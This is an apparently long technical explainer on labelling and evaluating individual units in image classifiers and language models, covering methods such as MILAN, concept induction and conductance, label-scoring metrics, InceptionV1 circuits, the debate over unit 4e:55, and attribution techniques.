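Leaving units unlabelled proved useful when Dreyer and colleagues examined units that mattered for the label "ox" but matched none of the concepts on their list. By looking at the pictures, they found units for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in the dataset's pictures of oxen. A method that always returns its best guess would have given these units wrong labels.

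### Written descriptions and knowledge bases

Some units respond to things that no word list is likely to contain. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) gives the example of a unit that responds to grass near animals, but not to grass alone. Its method, MILAN, takes the 15 pictures that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked, and writes a phrase. It chooses the description *d* of the regions *E* that maximises

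$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term measures how likely a person is to describe these regions with *d*. The second, weighted by λ = 0.2, lowers the score of phrases that people would use for many units. Suppose people would call the regions "water" with probability 0.2 and "splashes of water" with probability 0.1, but use "water" for one unit in 10 and "splashes of water" for one in 1,000. "Water" then scores about −1.15 and "splashes of water" about −0.92, so the more specific phrase becomes the label.

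Both probabilities come from models trained on 60,000 human descriptions, three for each of 20,000 units. On networks left out of training, MILAN's phrases were closer to what people wrote than network dissection's labels were. But MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for unit labels, notes that the need for human descriptions limits MILAN on tasks unlike those in its training data.

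*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human descriptions with trial and error. A language model proposes a label, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the label's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. The scores go back to the language model, which proposes another label, usually for ten rounds. In one case the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the final labels were not on the starting list of ImageNet class names.

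Concept induction takes candidate labels from a knowledge base and uses logic to choose among them. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied it to a 64-unit layer of a classifier for ten kinds of scene. For each unit, the method takes a set of pictures that activate the unit, a set that do not, a list of the objects in each picture, and a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. It returns a class, or a logical combination of classes, that should fit every picture that activates the unit and none of those that do not.

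An exact fit is rare, so the program ranks candidates by coverage, the share of all the pictures that a candidate sorts correctly. If "cross walk" fits 16 of 20 activating pictures and 3 of 20 others, it correctly includes 16 and excludes 17, so its coverage is (16 + 17)/40, or 0.825. People can follow every step of this reasoning, which is not true of a label from CLIP. However, the program can use only the listed objects. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) points out that such labels name the objects a unit responds to but not the visual properties that cause the response.

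### Contrastive labels

Labeling a unit from only its most activating pictures can confuse what the unit detects with something that often appears alongside it. If a unit detects cartons and many of the cartons have cats in them, "cat" fits the pictures as well as "carton" does. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) pairs each activating picture with a very similar one that activates the unit less than average. For the carton unit, this could be a picture of a cat without a carton, which shows that the unit is not responding to the cat.

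The method extends SemanticLens. Let $\phi^+$ be the CLIP embedding of an activating picture and $\phi^-$ that of its partner, both scaled to length 1. The method subtracts what they share:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-$$

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the subtraction, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Suppose a simplified embedding has two numbers, one for carton and one for cat. The activating picture is (0.6, 0.8) and its partner is (0, 1). Before subtraction, the cat number is larger. The dot product is 0.8, so the result is (0.6, 0) with γ = 1 and (0.6, 0.4) with γ = 0.5, and the carton number is larger in both cases. The method then adds up the results for all the pairs, giving more weight to pictures with higher activations, and finds the text closest to the sum.

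For one unit, other methods chose the label "spider" or "garden spider", while the contrastive method chose "spider web", which activated the unit much more strongly. But the contrastive method can subtract too much. When the contrasting pictures for an elephant unit showed other animals from the same habitat, the method labeled the unit "elephant tree", a kind of plant. Halving γ restored the label "African elephant".

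Bouanani and colleagues also tried the method on a version of CLIP trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They examined 64 units from a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-expresses a layer's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-5.2 generated possible labels from the activating and contrasting pictures. Several methods gave one unit the label "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how both sets of pictures were taken. Only the contrastive method gave it the label "longitudinal nail streaks".

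The overall results are less impressive. Each label's score was the correlation between the unit's activations and another model's estimates of how well the label fits each picture. The contrastive method averaged 0.253 at half strength and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.229, with standard errors of about 0.022, so the difference could easily be chance. At full strength the contrastive method scored 0.216. The paired pictures were so alike (average similarity 0.96) that subtraction also removed useful information. When the only available labels were the dataset's eight diagnoses, the full-strength method scored 0.122, the lowest of all.

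### Why high recall does not make a label right

Concept induction studies often confirm a label by collecting new pictures of the concept and measuring the share that activate the unit, which is the label's recall. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) requires a recall of at least 80%. Recall alone cannot show that a label is right, because a unit that activates on every picture has a recall of 100% for every label.

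Someone who sees the unit fire and reads "airplane" needs the precision, the share of firings that really mark an airplane. If π is the share of pictures with the concept, *r* is the recall and *q* is the off-target rate, the share of other pictures on which the unit fires, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

Suppose 2% of pictures contain airplanes, and a unit fires on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 pictures, it fires on 18 with airplanes and 98 without, so only about 16% of the pictures it fires on contain airplanes.

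Unit 150 has the same problem. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are airplanes, so about 0.2% of its pictures have one of those labels. If the unit accepted 85.6% of these and rejected 85.6% of the others, only about one accepted picture in 85 would have an airplane label. Requiring a higher activation level would improve the precision but miss more airplanes.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured off-target rates for the scene classifier's units, using pictures from Google Images. They counted a unit as firing at four levels, from any activation above zero to more than 60% of its recorded maximum:

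| Unit label | Recall (above 0) | Off-target (above 0) | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buffet | 83.6% | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| skyscraper (one unit) | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| skyscraper (three units together) | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The unit for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, has excellent recall, but it fires on nearly as many pictures without one, so an activation above zero is almost no evidence that a picture contains one. Requiring three skyscraper units to fire together cuts the off-target rate by more than half and lowers recall only slightly.

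The off-target rate does not give the share of a unit's detections that are wrong, because that share also depends on how common the object is. Dalal and colleagues call the rate an error margin, and they take the 12.4% for "buffet" to mean that at most about 12.4% of buffet detections are wrong. But if 1% of pictures showed a buffet, and the unit still detected 83.6% of them at the 20% level, about 94% of its detections would be wrong.

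The rates also vary between datasets. Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurement on ADE20K, the source of the classifier's training pictures. The off-target rate was significantly lower there in 72 of 132 comparisons, but for "buffet" at the 20% level it was about twice as high, at 25.8%.

### How to score a label

A useful score has to penalise both labels that are too narrow and those that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that fires on pets. The unit fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

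| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

They use "recall" and "precision" the other way round because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. Recall does not distinguish "pet" from "dog", and precision does not distinguish "pet" from "animal". IoU, computed here over whole pictures, is highest for the correct label, "pet". Researchers often check a label by showing people a unit's top pictures and asking whether the label fits them. This measures only precision, so "animal" would pass.

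Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests and applied them to 18 scores. One test removes a concept from half the pictures that have it, chosen at random, and the other adds it to random pictures until twice as many have it. A good score should fall in both tests. Only five passed both: IoU, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. In a separate comparison, on units with known functions, correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones.

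The AUC used by INVERT failed because it barely changes when a rare concept loses many of its labels. Suppose 2% of pictures contain airplanes and a unit ranks all of them above every other picture. If half of the airplane labels are missing, the AUC falls only from 1 to about 0.995, because unlabelled airplanes make up a tiny share of the pictures without the label. The IoU of a unit that fires on exactly the airplane pictures falls from 1 to 0.5. A unit can therefore have a high AUC for a label that covers only part of what it detects.

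Scores based on generated pictures have the same bias. A generator prompted with "poodle" produces only poodles, which may strongly activate a unit that responds to all dogs, and the score does not account for the missing breeds. This bias affects several recent results, including those for LINE. On the CoSy benchmark, LINE's average AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. LINE also had the advantage of sharing the benchmark's image generator, although it stayed ahead with a different one.

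Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add a test on real pictures. They correlate each unit's activations with another model's estimates of how well the unit's label fits each picture. LINE still came first overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Errors in the other model's estimates may partly explain these low correlations, but labels with a nearly perfect AUC predicted very little about how strongly the units respond to ordinary pictures.

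## Checking a unit's label, and what labels miss

The scores in the previous section all compare a unit's label with the pictures that activate the unit. The unit's connections allow a separate check. Its weights determine which units in the previous layer raise its activation and which lower it, and a correct label should make sense of those connections. If a unit labelled "car" takes most of its input from units for fur and whiskers, the label is probably wrong, even if it fits the unit's top pictures well.

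### Circuits in InceptionV1

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made this check by hand in *Zoom In* (2020), using InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. They called a group of connected units and the weights between them a circuit. One of their circuits ends in 4c:447 (unit 447 in layer 4c), which responds to cars. Three of the units that feed it respond to windows, car bodies and wheels.

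A filter is a small grid, so an input unit can have positive weights in one part of the grid and negative weights in another. Windows raise the car unit's activation when they are near the top of the grid and lower it when they are near the bottom. Wheels do the reverse. Car bodies raise the activation, especially towards the bottom. This matches the layout of a car, with windows above wheels, and is better evidence for the label "car" than a set of top pictures, which might fit "road" or "car park" equally well. It also implies that an upside-down car should activate the unit less, which anyone can test.

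A second circuit builds a dog's head over several layers from simpler parts such as fur and snouts. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Units in each pathway have positive weights to later units in the same pathway and negative weights to units in the other, so evidence for one direction counts against the other. A later unit adds the two pathways together and responds to a dog's head facing either way. Its connections show that it combines two cases, though it would look simple from its top pictures alone.

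The check depends on the labels of the input units. If the "wheel" unit responds to any dark disc, the circuit is weaker evidence for the label "car" than it appears. Researchers can check the labels layer by layer, back to edge detectors, whose weights they can compare directly with patterns of pixels, but this takes a lot of work for each unit.

A unit's connections can also show that it detects more than one kind of thing. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits polysemantic units, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, into purer features by identifying the different circuits that feed them. If a unit responds to two kinds of picture through two separate sets of inputs, a one-word label is unlikely to describe it well.

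### Attribution graphs

Weights show which units could influence each other, but not which ones did so for a particular output label. *Summit*, a 2019 system by Hohman, Park and colleagues, estimates this for whole classes. It runs all the training pictures of a class through InceptionV1 and counts which units are often among the most active in each layer. It estimates an earlier unit's influence on a later one by convolving the earlier unit's feature map with the part of the filter that connects the two units, then taking the highest value. It keeps the connections that are often among the strongest. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are units and whose links show how strongly one unit influences another.

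The graph for "tench", a freshwater fish, contained units for fingers, hands and people well before any unit for fish or scales. Many of the training photographs show anglers holding up their catch. A list of units from the last layers could easily have missed this.

Highest values and counts do not add up to anything in particular. A generalised form of integrated gradients does better on this point. It replaces the pixels with the units of one layer and the class score with the activation of a unit in a later layer. If $h_j$ is the later unit's activation as a function of the earlier activations $a$, and $a'$ is the baseline, then the share of earlier unit *i* is

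$$R_{i \to j} = (a_i - a'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_j\big(a' + \alpha(a-a')\big)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

Suppose a simplified car unit has weights of 1.0 for windows, 0.5 for bodies and 1.5 for wheels, a bias of −1.0, and a rule that sets negative results to zero. With all three inputs at 1, its activation is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. As the inputs rise together from a baseline of 0 to 1, the unit stays at zero for the first third of the way, so each input's share of the activation is two thirds of its weight. The shares are 0.67 for windows, 0.33 for bodies and 1.0 for wheels, which sum to 2.0.

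Repeating this between layers gives a graph with a number on every link. If the car unit contributes 0.6 to a class score, the graph can pass that amount back in the same proportions, with 0.2 for windows, 0.1 for bodies and 0.3 for wheels. The total is then correct at every layer, but the proportional split is a convention, not something the network computes. The node labels still come from the labelling methods described earlier.

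### The cat-and-car unit

Unit 55 in InceptionV1's layer 4e, usually written 4e:55, has the most disputed label of any unit in an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argued that these share no subtle feature, because images generated to activate the unit showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The unit became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that the unit acquired two unrelated features by chance.

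On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew this reading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the famous examples of arbitrary mixing were errors, including the ones he had helped to publish. He relabels 4e:55 "V shape". A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata said he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

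The new label also has to fit pictures without cats or cars that activate the unit. It fits several, including fox faces, flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, adds V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, and reports that balls, wheels and round faces push the unit's activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a snail's shell and a dobermann's face do not activate it. The dobermann is a slightly awkward case because its muzzle is hardly round.

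Researchers overlooked this for six years partly because of their method, feature visualization, in which a program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise a unit's activation as far as possible. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, and by 高's account the program tends to drift towards animal features, adding whiskers and fur even when an outline would be enough to activate the unit. A person who sees whiskers in the result will naturally label the unit "cat". Cammarata's team kept the artificial pictures closer to the activation patterns of real ones, and also looked at what drives the unit most strongly in the negative direction.

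In the earlier version of the essay, which 高 reported, the unit recognised only a geometric shape, not cats or cars. A revision on 30 October, which Head Topics describes, clarified that the unit still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a concession, because a unit that detected only V shapes ought to respond to a V drawn in ink as much as to a cat's face. If the unit also detects cats and cars, cat faces and car fronts may activate it more than other V shapes do, in which case "V shape" is too broad a label, as "animal" is for a unit that fires on pets.

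The press accounts of the case list examples but give no rates, so they cannot show how broad the label should be. The measurements from the previous section could show this. Here they would be the share of V-shaped things that activate the unit, the share of activating pictures that contain a V, and the unit's response to cats with round faces and cars seen from the side. The circuit provides another test. If cats and cars activate 4e:55 mostly through the same units for slanted edges, it is a shape detector. If cats activate it through units for eyes and whiskers, and cars through units for headlights and metal, the 2020 reading was closer to the truth.

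### Superposition and recursive generalization

The dispute over one unit reflects two explanations of why units respond to several things. One is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units. A layer with 500 units has only 500 fully independent directions, but the network may need to represent many more concepts. It can do so with some interference between them.

Two units can represent three concepts if activations can be negative. Let concept A be the pattern (1, 0), B the pattern (−0.5, 0.87) and C the pattern (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's pattern, adds the products and sets a negative result to zero. When only A is present, the result is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. When A and B are both present, the result is about 0.5 for each, which is too low. The scheme therefore works best for concepts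 that seldom occur together, such as a cat's face and the front of a car, and the concepts don't have to resemble each other. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a very small network that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons, and the network stored them in roughly this way.

Units can be polysemantic without superposition. A layer with two units and two concepts has room for one concept per unit, but if one unit carries the sum of the concepts and the other carries their difference, both units respond to both concepts.

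Cammarata's alternative to the shortage explanation is recursive generalization, in which a unit begins with one pattern and during training extends to things that resemble it in some respect, then to things that resemble those. In an example that 高 retells, a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow objects, round objects, dogs in flower fields and finally green broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the mixture arbitrary, although each step followed a resemblance. Cammarata traces the idea to work on CLIP's neurons. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes one that responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

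Under recursive generalization, a patient person could find a label that covers most of what a unit does, but under superposition there may be no such label. Researchers would then have to separate the concepts, usually with a sparse autoencoder, before labeling them.

The evidence from image models is mixed. In the only circuit that *Zoom In* offered as an example of superposition, a car feature spreads into a set of dog units in the next layer. Superposition would require a later unit to recover the car feature from that combination, and Cammarata now argues that none does. By 高's account, the "dog" units detect symmetrical-looking objects facing the camera, whether dogs or cars. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay's claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such pose units and that apparently nobody had noticed them.

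Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that later networks use, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained network. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though smaller ones had coarser units, such as one car unit where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This shows that messy units are avoidable, but it is weaker evidence about the original network. For that, Cammarata relies on retraining the old design and watching its least interpretable units spread into neighbouring concepts.

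A harsher experiment shrank a layer from 480 units, many of them for curves, to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If having too few units makes them respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts, many of the ten should have done so. But according to 高, all ten were interpretable and covered broader concepts. For example, a single unit for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. The layer may have been an easy case, because superposition works for concepts that rarely occur together, and curves and circles occur together in nearly every photograph.

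Researchers had found a family of curve units in InceptionV1's early layers, with gaps at some angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps and were not apparent in any single unit. The autoencoder also split some polysemantic units into more monosemantic features. If those additional detectors are real, part of what InceptionV1 represents has no unit of its own, and a list of labelled units would omit it even if every label were perfect. Cammarata's essay makes a good case that researchers called too many units arbitrary, but it does not refute Gorton's result.

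### Objections, and results from language models

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports two of his reasons. He thinks the essay uses too loose a definition of a unit with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

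The complaint that labels are too loose is hard to dismiss, because people can find something in common between almost any two things, and a label invented after looking at the pictures that activate a unit most will always fit them. But it is just as easy to reject a real concept because it is unfamiliar. A comment on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network's concepts need not be ones that people already know, and gives the analogy of a researcher who meets a detector for entropy without having studied thermodynamics. People can guard against both errors by testing whether a label such as "V shape" predicts which new pictures will activate the unit. If it does, the label is a discovery rather than a rationalisation.

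Nanda's other objections would apply even if every label were right. The Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers may understand some of what a unit does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. According to Head Topics, he also argues that a full understanding has to include how units connect into circuits. A correct "V shape" label on 4e:55 does not explain how the network tells a cat from a car, because that depends on the other units active at the same time.

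Much of the argument since October concerns language models, which predict text. A "neuron" in these models is again a single unit, but its inputs are words. Cammarata's best-known figures come from a preliminary audit of one such model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood, though these figures depend on the chosen thresholds. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model, Cammarata's estimate rose from 1.7% interpretable neurons in 2023 to about 70% with one main meaning in a random sample of 500. Both the tools and the criteria changed in between, so the increase does not measure the effect of either one alone.

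Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concerns a language model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations at every step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that dominated, though the study concludes that some are genuinely polysemantic. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a language model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

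Most labels describe what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the word "John" more likely both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of a Gospel. The two questions seem unrelated, and an automated label based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John.

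This finding doesn't settle the case of 4e:55. It comes from text, and it is about whether a unit contributes more than one concept at once, which is a strict condition. A unit that supports "cat" in one photograph and "car" in another never contributes both concepts to the same prediction, but it is still hard to give it one name. The method does carry over to images. Labels for image units usually describe the pictures that activate a unit, and the unit's effect on later units might suggest a better name.

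### Units that respond to what is missing

Round shapes lower the activation of unit 4e:55, but its label, "V shape", does not mention this. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *What is Missing?* that such omissions are common. They define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the picture lowers the unit's activation.

For a concept to suppress a unit, the unit needs a negative weight from another unit that detects the concept, and positive input from some other source. Suppose a dog classifier has a unit with a weight of 1.5 from a "collie coat" unit and −2.0 from a "Leonberger muzzle" unit, and it outputs zero when the weighted sum is negative. If the coat unit is at 0.8 and the muzzle unit is at zero, the activation is 1.2. It falls to 0.2 when the muzzle unit is at 0.5, and to zero when the muzzle unit is at 0.7. The unit responds to a collie's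 coat without a Leonberger's muzzle, so the label "collie coat" leaves out the muzzle's effect.

Standard attributions miss the other half because the muzzle unit is at zero in a photograph of a collie, so its weight of −2.0 contributes nothing. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero therefore credits the whole 1.2 to the coat. A pixel map can't show the missing muzzle either, because there are no pixels to mark for it. The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is instead an average photograph, and the muzzle unit is at 0.1 there, the missing muzzle contributes +0.2.

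Feature visualization fails too, because a picture that maximizes the unit's activation will leave the muzzle out. Labelling methods that start from a unit's most activating pictures also fail.

Hesse and colleagues propose two changes, both easy to make with existing tools:

- Compute the attribution for a label on pictures of other classes as well. In a photograph of a Leonberger, the muzzle gets a negative share of the collie score. They call this non-target attribution.
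- Search for the pictures or patches that minimise a unit's activation, measured before negative values become zero. After that step, a suppressed unit looks the same as one that is merely inactive.

One of their tests used a tiny network that had to decide whether a picture contained a green pixel. Its "no green pixel" output had a positive weight from a unit for red and blue and a negative weight from a unit for green. Ordinary integrated gradients highlighted only the red and blue pixels. The non-target version, applied to a picture with a green pixel, gave that pixel a negative attribution.

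For networks trained on ImageNet, they took the 100 pictures that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch, 48 pixels on each side, into a random corner. They averaged the unit's activation over these pictures and then over the units of the last layer before the classifier:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
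| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, a random patch lowered the unit's activation by about a tenth. The patch chosen to minimise the activation lowered it by 68% and 83%. Damage to the picture cannot explain a difference that large. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but in the same direction.

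The experiment also tested labels containing "not", such as "water and not blue", which an extension of network dissection can assign to a unit. Patches showing the concept after "not" lowered the activation no more than random patches did (from 2.53 to 2.51 in VGG19). Such a label shows only that the unit's active region rarely overlaps with the concept, not that the concept suppresses the unit.

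Hesse and colleagues repeatedly found that a unit important for one ImageNet class encoded both the presence of something from that class and the absence of something from a closely related one. Patches of Leonbergers, for instance, suppressed a unit for border collies. This is plausible because ruling out similar breeds helps a classifier more than ruling out cars, but they give only examples and don't count how often it happens.

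Their last experiment shows what can go wrong when an explanation covers only what is present. In ISIC, a dataset of skin photographs, some pictures of benign lesions contain colourful patches, and classifiers can learn to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The researchers exaggerated this by adding a patch to every benign training picture and to no malignant one. A known remedy penalises the network during training whenever the patch gets a share of the "benign" score. Hesse and colleagues also penalised any share, including a negative one, that the patch had in the "malignant" score. The table gives the fraction of test pictures that each network classified correctly:

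| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| presence only | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| presence and absence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

With the usual remedy, adding a patch to pictures of malignant lesions still cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.17, because the network had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. An attribution of the "benign" score would make the problem look mostly solved. The new penalty raised accuracy on the patched pictures from 0.17 to 0.43.

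A patch still halves the network's accuracy on malignant lesions after training with Hesse and colleagues' method, so the method has not fully removed the bias. They conclude that it has because average accuracy on pictures without patches is 0.81, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data, but accuracy on those pictures does not measure the effect of a patch. The method also roughly doubled the computation needed for training. Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative non-target attribution does not by itself prove that a unit encodes an absence.

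### "It saw a cat because of unit X"

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "tabby cat", and an attribution gives unit 4e:55 a large share of the score. Changing the unit's label from "cat face" to "V shape" doesn't change that share, but it does affect what a reader expects the classifier to do next.

Labelling the unit "cat face" makes the explanation nearly circular and misleading about errors. If the classifier reports a cat in a photograph of a bullet train, a reader given that label will look for something that resembles whiskers, while a reader given the label "V shape" will look at the train's nose. Someone who trusts the label "cat face" and switches the unit off to reduce false reports of cats may be surprised when the classifier gets worse at recognising cars.

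A label can also be accurate but incomplete. "Cat face" describes some of what activates 4e:55, but if the unit supports "sports car" almost as much as "tabby cat", it adds little to the cat's lead over the car, just as "mane" added little to the lead of "horse" over "zebra". An explanation that names only 4e:55 then omits the evidence from other units that separates the two labels.

A label that leaves out what lowers a unit's activation causes a different mistake. Round shapes lower this unit's activation, but a reader who knows only that V shapes raise it would expect no change if a ball were added to the photograph. A more accurate label would be "V-shaped outlines, including cat faces and car fronts, with round shapes lowering activation". This label is clumsier than "cat" and still needs rates to show how often it holds, but it lets the reader predict how the unit will respond to the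 ball.

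## Measuring how much a unit contributes to a prediction

For a unit in the last layer, the contribution is its weight times its activation, which can be computed from one run of the network. Unit 4e:55 is several layers earlier, so its activation reaches the "tabby cat" score through many later units. Several methods add up those effects, and they can give very different answers for the same unit and photograph.

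A unit's activation alone is a poor guide to how much it contributes to a prediction. Experiments on CLIP in *From What to How* (2025) suggest that some highly active components contribute nothing to the match between a picture and its class name, and that others reduce it.

### Gradients and conductance

The simplest extension to earlier layers replaces the weight with the gradient:

$$C_k = a_k\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_k}$$

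In the last layer, the gradient is the weight, so the result is the same as before. One forward and one backward pass give this number for every unit in the network. Some researchers measure the activation from its average instead of from zero, replacing $a_k$ with $(a_k - \bar a_k)$. The result then estimates how far the score would move if the unit were held at its average. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses this version to rank the units of a vision transformer.

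The formula uses the gradient at a single point, so, like a saliency map, it assigns no contribution to a unit whose effect has levelled off. It can also overstate a contribution. If a unit's activation *y* is 1.1 and the next step outputs max(0, *y* − 1), the output is only 0.1, but gradient times activation is 1.1.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use examples of this kind to argue for a measure they call conductance. It starts from integrated gradients. The chain rule splits the gradient at each step from the baseline to the picture into the parts that pass through each unit of a chosen layer, and a unit's conductance is the total that passes through it:

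$$\text{Cond}_k(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If *y* rises from zero to 1.1 in the example, conductance correctly gives the unit 0.1. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to calculate. But Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that it equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path the activations follow as the picture fades in. Standard software can compute this with one backward pass per step.

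Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four measures with the drop in the class score when they switched off one filter. They used 100 ImageNet pictures and the ten highest-ranked filters for each picture. The correlation was 0.07 for activation alone, 0.487 for internal influence, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. Internal influence averages the gradient but ignores how much the unit's activation changed. As they point out, the test does favour gradient times activation, because switching off one filter is close to measuring a gradient. For the same reason, gradient times activation, which takes little compute, is a good choice for anyone who wants to know what switching off one filter would do.

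Conductance did well in a test that involved switching off several filters. On average, switching off the top 3.7 of the network's 5,484 filters by conductance was enough to change the predicted label, and only three of the 100 pictures needed more than ten. Switching off the top ten by internal influence changed the label for only five pictures.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units in the layer below. It then divides each unit's amount among the units below that, and so on down to the pixels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule. If unit *i* sends $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit *j*, and $z_j$ is the sum of everything that *j* receives, then

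$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

In the horse detector, the "mane" unit had an activation of 0.9 and contributed 1.8 to the score. Suppose its 0.9 came from three earlier units, with 0.6 from "dark fringe", 0.5 from "neck" and −0.2 from "fence". LRP gives them 1.2, 1.0 and −0.4, which again sum to 1.8.

Each figure is the input multiplied by 2.0, the weight from "mane" to "horse", so gradient times activation would give the same answer. The basic rule always matches gradient times activation in networks whose only nonlinearity is setting negative sums to zero, provided the units have no biases. The rule also becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. If "fence" sent −1.09 instead, the mane unit's activation would be 0.01, and its relevance of 0.02 would split into 1.2, 1.0 and −2.18. Practical versions of LRP change the rule in some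 layers, which makes their results differ from gradient times activation. *RelP* (2025) reports that in language models, using LRP's coefficients in place of gradients gives better estimates of the effect of overwriting a component.

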